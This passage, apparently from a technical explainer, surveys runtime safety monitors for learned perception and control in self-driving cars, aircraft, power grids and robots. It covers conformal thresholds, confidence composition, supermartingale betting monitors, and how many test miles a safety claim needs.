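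A second monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its intended landing approach, and a third compared the network's internal features with those of correct detections. The third was the most selective, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the pictures. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures the network had handled correctly.

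Dario and colleagues then distorted the pictures:

- In the heaviest fog, the picture-based monitor rejected 95% of the pictures, although the network was right on 71% of them.
- Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate rose to 39%. The monitor still rejected only 19% of the pictures and missed 85% of the errors.
- Under the heaviest noise, the picture-based monitor rejected everything, while the monitor of internal features caught only 6% of the errors.

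The last result is a reason to combine monitors, since noise that disturbs the network can also disturb the features a monitor takes from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check, which tests whether the features the network relies on for its answer are present. An image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are missing.

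### Confidence and agreement

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws. A low score can be a useful warning about that box, but an overlooked pedestrian has no box and therefore no score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used recorded drives to test a confidence monitor on a lidar detector. The monitor flagged a frame if the detector's highest score in it was low. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames.

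Yatbaz and colleagues compared monitors by randomly pairing a frame that had a miss with one that didn't, and measuring how often each monitor rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious. The confidence monitor did so 43.6% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one high confidence score more likely.

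One network's confidence score is a crude measure of uncertainty. Engineers can get a better measure by training several networks and checking how much their answers differ. But if all the networks learned from the same pictures, they may all miss the same pedestrian.

Comparing measurements with each other needs no labels either. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) gives such rules for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The estimate must not jump about or stay frozen for long. The aircraft must not be well to the right of the centreline and still pointing right for more than ten seconds. These rules would catch a frozen picture or an erratic network, but they could miss an estimate that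 is always two metres off, because it would neither jump nor freeze.

The monitor tolerates short, infrequent breaches to avoid too many false alarms. That is reasonable at taxiing speed, but the city car travels 15 metres for each second its monitor waits.

One of He and Schumann's rules allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. The network was trained on pictures taken at 9:00, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that made the system fail. The time of day predicts shadows only roughly, since an overcast afternoon has none, but a monitor can check the time without knowing the aircraft's true position.

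### Training a monitor on degraded pictures

Engineers can also produce errors on purpose and train a second model to recognise the conditions that cause them. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out a process with seven steps:

1. List what could degrade the input, such as fog or grease on the lens, and write functions that imitate the effects.
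2. Apply these functions to clean pictures at several strengths and in every combination.
3. Run the learned component on each degraded set and record its accuracy.
4. Give each set a safety level, using accuracy thresholds that follow from the system's safety analysis.
5. Divide the labelled pictures into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to recognise the safety level from a picture alone.
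7. Test the monitor.

They tried this on a classifier of speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on 4,110 clean pictures. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 sets of pictures, 102,750 in total. If the classifier was at least 70% accurate on a set, the set's label was normal driving. Between 40% and 70%, the car would limit its speed, and below 40% it would stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen sets got the first label, seven the second and three the third. The trained monitor picked the right label for 92% of the test pictures.

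Always answering "normal" would have been right 60% of the time, so the monitor did learn something, but it learned to recognise haze and blur rather than individual errors. In a set where the classifier is 71% accurate, every picture is labelled "normal", including the 29% it misclassifies. The test pictures also had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training pictures, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle real fog, which gets thicker with distance.

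Vardal and colleagues say that more realistic tests are needed, and that different labels could produce more missed alarms or more false ones. The 70% and 40% figures are themselves starting claims about how many misread signs a car can tolerate, and in this example they are only assumed.

### Predicting a missed object

Later designs try to predict errors in individual frames. *LFA* (2026) points out that an average accuracy score can hide a single missed object, so it instead labels a frame as an error if any real object in it has no matching detection.

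Yatbaz and colleagues trained their own monitor on labels of this kind. It summarises the lidar detector's internal activity in each of four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, since a failure may develop gradually as something blocks the view. It ranked the frame with a miss as more suspicious 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used only one frame.

That is much better than the confidence monitor, but it isn't good enough to control a car. To catch 95% of the frames with misses, the monitor had to raise an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without any. In 1,000 frames, about 152 would contain a miss, and the monitor would catch 145 of them but raise 643 false alarms. With a threshold that caught only half the misses, it would still raise false alarms in 24% of the frames without misses. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism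 on its own.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a person detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs without the monitor, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

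They then applied the same threshold to other kinds of pictures. Among the pictures the monitor accepted, the detector found 71.4% of the people in those with rain, snow or fog, 29.5% in sketches and 19.3% in cartoons. The weather result is more relevant to driving than the other two. On ordinary photographs, the new monitor beat a simple measure of distance from the training data by 19 percentage points, but its average lead across the six unfamiliar kinds of picture was 1.4 points.

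### Readable rules that caught few errors

An engineer can't easily tell why a neural monitor raised an alarm. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that people can read. They ran an object detector on pictures from ordinary driving and recorded the weather, place, time of day, brightness and contrast, along with whether the detector had missed anything. Their algorithm sorted the pictures by these conditions into ten groups, each represented by a typical picture. The groups are "fuzzy", so a picture can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. The algorithm linked eight groups to reliable detection and two to unreliable detection, including one of dark, low-contrast pictures of city streets on clear nights.

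Salvi and colleagues excluded the two unreliable groups from the operational design domain, then tested the monitor on new pictures within that domain. The results don't support their abstract's claim that the monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. The detector still missed something in about 40% of the pictures, and the fuzzy monitor caught only 4% of these errors, while a monitor that raised alarms at random caught about half. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the most important errors, in which the detector failed to detect a stopped car ahead.

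The monitor raised false alarms on only 1.4% of pictures, mainly because it raised few alarms of any kind. The error rate was still 40% after the exclusions, so it is hard to accept Salvi and colleagues' argument that the exclusions had left little for a monitor to improve. The groups seem more useful in a safety case, where they give a separate miss rate for each set of conditions.

### Failure rates by situation

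Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop this use. CUBICS doesn't judge individual pictures. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and counts successes and failures in each. If the detector has found $r$ people and missed $s$ in a situation, the estimated chance that it finds the next one is

$$\frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

The added numbers represent a starting estimate of 50%, with the same weight as two observations. If the detector has encountered only one truck on a foggy night and missed it, the estimate is 33% instead of zero, and CUBICS marks this estimate as highly uncertain.

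Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector trained on the same collection of driving pictures that Salvi and colleagues used. Some of the results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

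The first row alone would give an engineer no reason to keep the car off the road in fog at dawn. The last row covers only 22 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. But even 44% is well below the overall result, so the developers should either exclude this situation or collect more data on it.

When it is unclear which situation the car is in, CUBICS splits the evidence by probability. If fog is 80% likely, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. Consistently misidentifying the situation is more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose quickly because there were so few real fog results to outweigh them.

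Someone also has to label the outcomes, so the counts come from tests or from recordings that people check later. The method starts from two claims. The first is that the failure rate is constant within each situation. But at night a detector may miss people in dark clothing far more often than the nighttime average suggests, and in fog it may reliably detect a person who is close. The second is that the list of situations is complete. A longer list helps only if there is enough data for each situation, and ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 situations.

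### A threshold from 99 scores

Most of these monitors produce a score, and developers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction uses data to choose this threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Suppose the city car's developers have recorded 99 encounters in which the detector missed a person. They run the monitor on each one and sort the scores, where a higher score means a more suspicious encounter. The lowest six are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24. The developers want the monitor to fail to raise an alarm in at most 5% of future misses.

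1. The next miss will bring the number of cases to 100.
2. If nothing distinguishes it from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order.
3. It will be lower than the fifth-lowest recorded score only if it takes one of the bottom five places. The chance of that is 5 in 100.
4. The developers therefore set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, 0.22, and the monitor raises an alarm at 0.22 or above.

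In general, with $n$ recorded misses and a permitted missed-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The same reasoning gave the bound of $1/(n+1)$ for a time gap learned from recorded drives.

The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the monitor then meets the 5% rate only by raising many false alarms, as the lidar monitor did in three quarters of the good frames. The method needs recorded misses, at least 19 for a rate of 5% and 9,999 for a rate of one in 10,000. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 that the developers might have collected. If the cases are independent, the threshold they get from their own set has about a one-in-twenty chance of missing more than 9%.

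Step 2 makes the crucial assumption, called exchangeability, that shuffling the recorded cases together with the new one would not change any probabilities. Ninety-nine successive frames of the same pedestrian don't meet this condition, because they amount to little more than one case. Ninety-nine summer encounters don't meet it either if the car is now driving in November. Updating the detector also breaks the assumption, because the new version will make different mistakes.

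### What happened on two power grids

A study of power grids shows most clearly how much damage results when exchangeability fails. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) examines how grid operators check whether losing any single line would overload another. Fully calculating every possible outage takes too long, so operators use a quick approximation to give each outage a danger score and skip those with low scores. Manoharan calibrated the cut-off on historical data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload.

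He then changed the load in simulations of three public test networks. On two of them, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages now caused an overload. On the third, the share stayed within the 15% budget. Under heavy load on the largest network, the approximation predicted no overload for a large group of outages that all caused one, so no cut-off could separate them from the harmless ones. Even a version that kept adjusting its cut-off during operation couldn't get the share of skipped outages that caused an overload much below 50%.

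This study is about grid screening, and its score came from a simplified physical model instead of a neural network, so the 50% to 86% figures are not a forecast for cars. But the same calibration argument applies, and all three cut-offs had met the budget on the historical data.

To remedy this, Manoharan runs the full calculation on a small random sample of current outages and recalibrates each time. This kept all three networks within the budget and still saved 29% to 75% of the full calculations. In a separate test on a heavily loaded network, a new controller that minimised cost changed the grid's operation so much that the saving fell to 16%.

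A car can't get the right answer while driving, because it has no slower calculation that would reveal whether a pedestrian was there. A fleet operator can send frames to human labellers and recalibrate the monitor from their answers, but those arrive after the drive. The sample also has to be random. If the labellers see only the frames that triggered an alarm, they will never find the errors the monitor missed.

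### Error rates that belong in the safety case

The city car's developers therefore need to attach conditions to any claim that a monitor covers the detector's mistakes. Such a claim might read: "In daylight on city streets, with the current camera and detector software, the monitor raises an alarm in at least 95% of the encounters in which the detector misses a person within 40 metres, and raises less than one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres." None of the perception monitors described here has come close to achieving both of those rates.

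The 95% may not hold outside the conditions in which the developers measured it. If low sun and dark coats in November raise the monitor's missed-alarm rate from 5% to 50%, ten times as many of the detector's misses go unnoticed, even if the detector gets no worse. The monitor would not report this change, because it is silent both when it misses an error and when the car is driving safely. The developers have to check the season, light, camera and software version separately, and stop relying on the 95% when any of them leaves the measured range.

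## Can a system test its own starting assumptions while it runs?

The perception monitors described so far look for signs that a network has made a mistake. A monitor can also check whether a safety proof still applies. Suppose the developers prove that the city car always stops in time if the road allows braking of at least 6 m/s². If wet leaves make braking that hard impossible, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring each assumption behind such a proof during operation and combining the results into a single measure of confidence that the proof still applies.

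### Six assumptions about an underwater vehicle

Their example is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. It has to follow the pipe at a constant distance and steer round obstacles without losing the pipe. Learned components interpret its two sonars and choose the steering commands. The team computed every state that a model of the vehicle could reach and verified that the model met these requirements. The proof relied on assumptions such as these:

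- $A_1$: the vehicle's true state is one for which the proof succeeded.
- $A_2$: the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.
- $A_3$: the measured distance to an obstacle is roughly right.
- $A_4$: the measured distance and heading to the pipe are roughly right.
- $A_5$: the detector doesn't miss an obstacle.
- $A_6$: the detector doesn't report an obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six at every moment would cause needless alarms. If the detector reports nothing, it can't be making a false report, and the distance to an obstacle plays no part in the steering. If it does report an obstacle, $A_5$ is irrelevant. The proof therefore applies when

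$$(\text{nothing detected} \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \;\vee\; (\text{obstacle detected} \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

Ruchkin and colleagues' printed formula swaps $A_5$ and $A_6$, which contradicts their explanation. A monitor built from it would check for false reports when the detector reports nothing, and would never check for a missed obstacle. People who write rules in temporal logic make similar mistakes, and this one shows that the list of assumptions needs as much checking as any other starting rule.

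The vehicle can't directly check whether most of these assumptions hold. For example, it can't check the sonar's accuracy because the sonar is its only way to measure the distance to an obstacle. Each monitor therefore outputs a probability that its assumption holds. If a monitor is calibrated, its assumption holds in 80% of the cases where it outputs 80%.

### How dependence changes the answer

Combining the probabilities requires some knowledge of how the assumptions fail together. Say that two assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%:

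| How the failures are related | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They never fail together | 80% | 100% |
| They fail independently | 81% | 99% |
| They always fail together | 90% | 90% |

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the middle row. The first column applies when a proof needs both assumptions. There the product is 81%, close to the worst case of 80%, which comes from adding the two 10% chances that an assumption is false and subtracting the total from 100%. With five assumptions at 95% each, the product is 77% and the worst case is 75%.

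The second column applies when only one of two redundant sensors has to work. If murky water blinds both at once, the chance that neither works is 10%, not the 1% calculated by assuming independence. The two reactor shutdown channels have the same problem. Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of violation. That exception matters for redundant sensors. When a proof needs every assumption to hold, a shared cause means that multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that they all hold, which is the safer error.

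A follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), compared several ways to combine the confidences of two monitors. Multiplying them lets separate teams develop and calibrate their monitors without sharing data. The paper's bound on the product's error holds only if the two assumptions are independent given the combined confidence and each monitor captures everything relevant to its own assumption. Other methods learn the dependence from recordings of both monitors running together.

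The tests used a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, and a simulated underwater vehicle, the same one as before, whose fin sometimes stuck. For the underwater vehicle, the researchers paired moments that led to a safe outcome with moments that didn't. The product's confidence was higher for the safe moment in 82% of pairs, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate monitors. A Bayesian method that had learned from joint recordings reached 92%. For the car, the product scored 78%, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors.

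Ranking moments by safety is easier than estimating the probability of safety accurately. In its worst confidence band, the product of the monitors' confidences overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence fixed this on the underwater vehicle but hardly helped on the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidence as an early warning, not to make the final decision about whether the system is safe.

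A failed assumption doesn't always lead to harm. When the combined assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. These figures are low because the chosen assumptions matter to safety. With less relevant assumptions, the monitor would raise many alarms in cases where no harm followed.

Calibration also needs recorded runs for which someone knows whether each assumption held. As with conformal calibration, the result may not carry over to new conditions. Zheng and colleagues stress that a calibrated threshold is not a formal guarantee.

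### A number that should fall

Instead of estimating each assumption separately, a monitor can test a prediction that follows from all of them. A certificate supplies such a prediction. It is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, and if the assumed model is right, the number falls on average at each step by at least a stated amount. (A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a supermartingale, so researchers speak of supermartingale certificates.)

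A barrier certificate $B$ is the version used to show that a system stays safe. It must meet three conditions:

1. $B$ is never negative.
2. $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all three hold, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of $B$ at its starting state. If that value is 0.02, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 98%.

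Developers can check the first two conditions by looking at the function. The third depends on how the world behaves, and a single observation can't refute it, because chance may push the function's value up at any step even when it falls on average. Two papers from October 2026 solve this problem with methods that accumulate evidence over many steps.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate their method with a robot that climbs a hill. It starts at a distance of 10 from its target. At each step it either moves forward by 0.01 or slips back by 0.01, and it stops once the distance is 1 or less. The developers assume that it slips a quarter of the time. The certificate is simply the distance to the target, and its expected change per step is

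$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times(-0.01) + \tfrac{1}{4}\times(+0.01) = -0.005$$

If the assumption is right, the robot is certain to reach its target, taking about 1,800 steps on average. But the ground slopes between distances 7 and 3, and the developers' model leaves this out. Slips become more frequent as the slope steepens, and are most frequent at a distance of 5.

### Betting against the certificate

The monitor plays a betting game on paper. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, stakes a fraction of its wealth on the claim that the distance will fall by less than the certificate requires. The step then gets a score. Giacobbe and colleagues add the required 0.005 to the actual change and divide by 0.02, so a slip scores $+\tfrac{3}{4}$ and a forward step scores $-\tfrac{1}{4}$. With a stake of $\lambda$ and a score of $W$, the wealth changes as follows:

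$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times (1 + \lambda W)$$

At a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the expected score is zero and the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. No choice of stakes can then increase the average wealth, provided the monitor sets each stake before it observes the result. If slips are more common, the wealth tends to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of a false alarm that the developers will accept.

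A result known as Ville's inequality limits false alarms. For a wealth that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average,

$$P\bigl(\text{the wealth ever reaches } 1/\delta\bigr) \le \delta$$

To see why, suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and a gambler stops as soon as their wealth reaches 100. In a fair game, their expected final wealth can't be more than 1. If the chance of reaching 100 is $p$, those outcomes contribute at least $100p$ to the expected wealth, and the other outcomes can't lower it because wealth is never negative. So $100p$ is at most 1, and $p$ is at most 0.01.

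The argument holds however long the game lasts, so the 1% covers the robot's whole working life. By contrast, an engineer who repeats an ordinary statistical test with a 1% error rate on 100 independent batches of data has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

How soon the alarm comes depends on how wrong the assumption is. If the robot slips half the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

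$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.375 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.875 \approx 0.092$$

per step. Reaching a wealth of 100 requires growth of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which takes about 50 steps. Here is the same calculation for the other slip rates that Giacobbe and colleagues use at the steepest point, with the stake held at 0.5:

| True slip probability | Loss of progress | Average growth in log wealth per step | Steps to an alarm at $\delta = 0.01$ |
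|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | none | −0.021 | usually never |
| 5/16 | a quarter | 0.008 | about 600 |
| 3/8 | half | 0.036 | about 130 |
| 1/2 | all | 0.092 | about 50 |

In the second row, the robot still reaches its target, but more slowly. An alarm would be correct because the certificate's guaranteed decrease of 0.005 per step does not hold, but this failure is not necessarily dangerous.

Making $\delta$ much smaller adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. At a slip probability of 1/2, cutting the permitted chance of a false alarm from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the delay only from 50 steps to 150. A small $\delta$ matters for a fleet, because a 1% limit per car would still permit up to ten false alarms among 1,000 cars. Developers can also divide $\delta$ among several certificate conditions. This works regardless of how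 the conditions depend on each other, unlike multiplying confidences.

### Choosing the stakes

The 50-step figure assumes that the monitor stakes half its wealth from the moment the slope begins and that the slip rate stays at 1/2. A real monitor has no advance information about when the slope will begin. If it staked half its wealth from the first step, its wealth would typically shrink to about five millionths of its starting value during the 600 steps of level ground, and it would have to recover that loss before it could raise an alarm.

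The monitor described by Giacobbe and colleagues keeps part of its starting wealth in reserve and uses it to open new accounts at intervals, so that some accounts have no old losses. It also sets each stake by predicting the next score from past ones, and stakes nothing when the past scores suggest a loss. The prediction can weight all remembered steps equally, favour recent steps, or favour steps that began near the robot's present position. Several of these strategies can run side by side, each with a share of the wealth. A poor prediction delays the alarm but can't break the limit on false alarms.

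In the hill experiments, with a threshold of 20, the monitor that weighted all steps equally had a median delay of 588 steps after the robot entered the slope. Giving more weight to recent steps over a suitable period reduced the delay to 441 steps. A delay of 50 steps therefore usefully illustrates the method but is too optimistic as a forecast.

They then tested the monitors on changed versions of published control problems, with 50 runs per setting and $\delta = 0.05$. Some of the results were:

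| Fault | Steps that break the certificate | Alarms with equal weights | Alarms when favouring nearby states | Median delay when favouring nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3,043 steps |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 732 steps |
| Water surges into a tank, 35% chance per step | 5.5% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | none |
| Water surges into a tank, 45% chance per step | 11% | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 28,507 steps |
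| Steering feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 of 50 | 16 of 50 | none |
| Steering feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2,264 steps |

(A median delay exists only if at least half of the runs raised an alarm.)

With weaker heating, the certificate fails only at some temperatures and holds on average over the whole run, so a monitor that weights all steps equally does not detect the failure. A monitor that gives more weight to past steps at similar temperatures can bet against the certificate when a temperature at which it failed returns. Across all 18 faulty control settings, giving more weight to nearby states led to an alarm in 84% of runs, compared with 30% for equal weights.

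The 5% loss of steering feedback broke the certificate at every step, but every monitor missed it in more than half of the runs because the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. In further tests on neural controllers with learned certificates, the alarm rates were 43% with more weight on nearby states and 11% with equal weights. Nobody had verified those certificates under the adapted conditions, even without a fault, so the alarm rates can't be read as rates of correct detection.

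### Certificates learned from data

A neural network can learn a barrier certificate from examples, but the certificate may be false from the start. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of bet to such certificates in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their monitor stakes wealth on a rise in the barrier value and sets the stake based on recent changes in that value.

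Two systems with valid certificates were tested with 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states. False alarms were allowed in at most 5% of runs. With the standard threshold, the first system had false alarms in 0.9% of runs from its worst starting state, and the second system had none.

They also tested two certificates that they had shown to be invalid. In one case, a valid certificate became false when an extra disturbance began at step 100. In the other, training had produced a false certificate. The monitor raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from about 80% of the starting states. A simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the barrier value reaches 20 times its starting value, exceeded that 5% rate from only 18% and 24% of the starting states in the two cases. The simpler method amounts to staking as much as possible at every step, so it loses wealth whenever the barrier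 value falls.

Cao and colleagues also let developers change the threshold over time. Starting high and lowering it avoids alarms over brief disturbances at the start and keeps the 5% limit. Starting low and raising it gives earlier alarms but weakens the limit.

They used the second kind on a simulated robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers injected faults such as rotating the model's commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. The results for 180 runs with faults were:

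| | No monitor | Arm stops at the alarm | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Runs that completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm. That is encouraging, but the rising threshold had increased the guaranteed limit from 10% to about 27% per run, and even this limit assumes the learned barrier is valid.

Stopping the arm prevented about three quarters of the exits from the workspace. It hardly affected the number of completed tasks, because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks. With a constant threshold, 40 runs still left the workspace, compared with 65 when the threshold started high.

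### Updates after an alarm

The third column comes from a repair that used the recorded runs. For each fault, the researchers collected three additional runs, which ended at the alarm or when the arm left the box. They fitted a simple linear relation between the commands and the hand's actual movements, then used it to correct later commands. The update didn't require knowing which fault had occurred.

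Early alarms protect the arm but leave less data for repairing the model. On the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the early-alarm setting stopped the arm after 23 to 38 steps, and the repaired model completed 1 of 20 runs. With the constant threshold, the arm moved longer during data collection, and the repaired model completed 16 of 20 runs.

The updates to the two invalid certificates are harder to judge. For the false certificate from training, the researchers retrained the controller and the certificate together, and the share of runs that became unsafe fell from 42.9% to 0.04%. For the certificate that the disturbance had invalidated, they retrained only the certificate, which changed the test without changing how the system behaved. Alarms fell from 47% of runs to none, but no run had been unsafe before the update either.

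Retraining a certificate after an alarm is legitimate if the new certificate is true, but an end to the alarms doesn't prove that it is. A function that equals 1 everywhere meets all three conditions in any world, so it would never raise an alarm. It also guarantees nothing, because a starting value of 1 allows a 100% chance of harm. Cao and colleagues penalise high starting values during training, which makes this outcome less likely. Anyone who retrains a certificate should still report its starting values with its alarm rate, and the safety case needs its own revision after such an alarm.

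### An alarm 75 metres too late

Ville's inequality limits false alarms and says nothing about missed ones. Giacobbe and colleagues do prove a separate bound on the delay, but only for a violation that continues without interruption and has at least a known strength. If a monitor with its full wealth available stakes a suitable constant fraction, and the average score is at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

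$$N = \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,\gamma}$$

steps. For a hill robot that slips half the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is 973 steps, and halving $\varepsilon$ would quadruple it. The bound is cautious, but it shows why weak violations are so hard to detect.

Even 50 steps can be too long to wait for an alarm. If the city car took ten readings per second and its monitor needed 50 of them, the car would travel 75 metres at full speed before the alarm, more than three times its stopping distance on a dry road. In Cao and colleagues' tests, some faults pushed the robot arm out of its workspace before the monitor had enough evidence, within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. On the system with the false certificate, stopping at the alarm roughly halved the unsafe runs, but 22.7% of runs still became unsafe.

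*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends that, for every assumption they monitor, developers state how often the signal updates, what response an alarm requires and the deadline for that response. By that standard, a betting monitor suits faults that develop over many journeys, such as worn brakes, but it can't replace the gap monitor, which reacts to a single reading.

### Roads the car hasn't driven

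A system collects evidence only from the states it visits. While the hill robot is on level ground, its slips match the assumption and its monitor should raise no alarm, although the certificate is already false for the slope ahead. Likewise, Cao and colleagues' monitor raised no alarms in runs that ended at step 100, when the disturbance was due to begin. A city car that drives through a dry summer collects no evidence about wet leaves, so a year without alarms supports its braking assumption only for the roads and weather it has driven in. Even a rainy month may contain few useful steps, because only hard braking reveals how much grip the road provides.

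The monitor also needs accurate information about the system's state. In one of Giacobbe and colleagues' heating tests, the controller's temperature estimate was up to three degrees too low, while the monitor received the true value. The certificate for the robot arm used 134 physical coordinates from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its cameras. If the controller and the monitor share a faulty sensor, the barrier value may appear to fall as required while the real system approaches danger.

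The definition of "unsafe" isn't tested. Developers supply the set of unsafe states, and the second condition requires the certificate to be at least 1 there. The bet tests only the third condition, which limits how the certificate's value changes. For the robot arm, "unsafe" meant leaving the box, so an arm that crushed someone's fingers against the drawer inside the box would count as safe. If the city car's developers define "unsafe" as a small gap to the vehicle ahead, the certificate's value can fall as predicted while the car hits a cyclist coming out of the side street.

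## How much safety can be claimed on the first day of operation?

A monitor that bets against a certificate needs operating steps to bet on, and there are none when operation begins. The city car's developers must still state in the safety case how rarely the car will hurt someone. They have only their test drives and their reasons for trusting the design, and the strength of the claim that each supports can be calculated.

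### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose the developers want to show, by driving alone, that their car is no worse than this. If the car's true rate is $p$ deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The developers can claim the rate $p$ with 95% confidence once a worse car would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting $e^{-pn}$ to 0.05 gives

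$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated this figure in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. A single death during the driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

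Fewer test miles support a much weaker claim. Philip Koopman (2023), a self-driving car safety engineer, lists "We have 5 million miles of testing" among the industry's overstated claims. By the same formula, five million miles without a death show only that the car is no more than 55 times as deadly as the average human driver. Less testing is needed when the claim is modest. If a farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, 3,000 miles without a failure are enough to show that it meets that limit.

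### What the assessor believed beforehand

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nothing else is known about the car. In practice, an assessor has also seen the design, the proofs about the monitor's code and the results of simulated driving. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the road tests. The assessor first uses the knowledge to assign a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior), then raises or lowers each probability according to how likely the road test results would be at that rate.

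A Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody can justify all of those probabilities. When the tests contain no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

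Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to the RAND example. Their assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average human driver, which means a rate of at most $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ deaths per mile. The claim is still only that the car is as safe as a human driver ($p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$). The worst prior puts all the probability on two rates:

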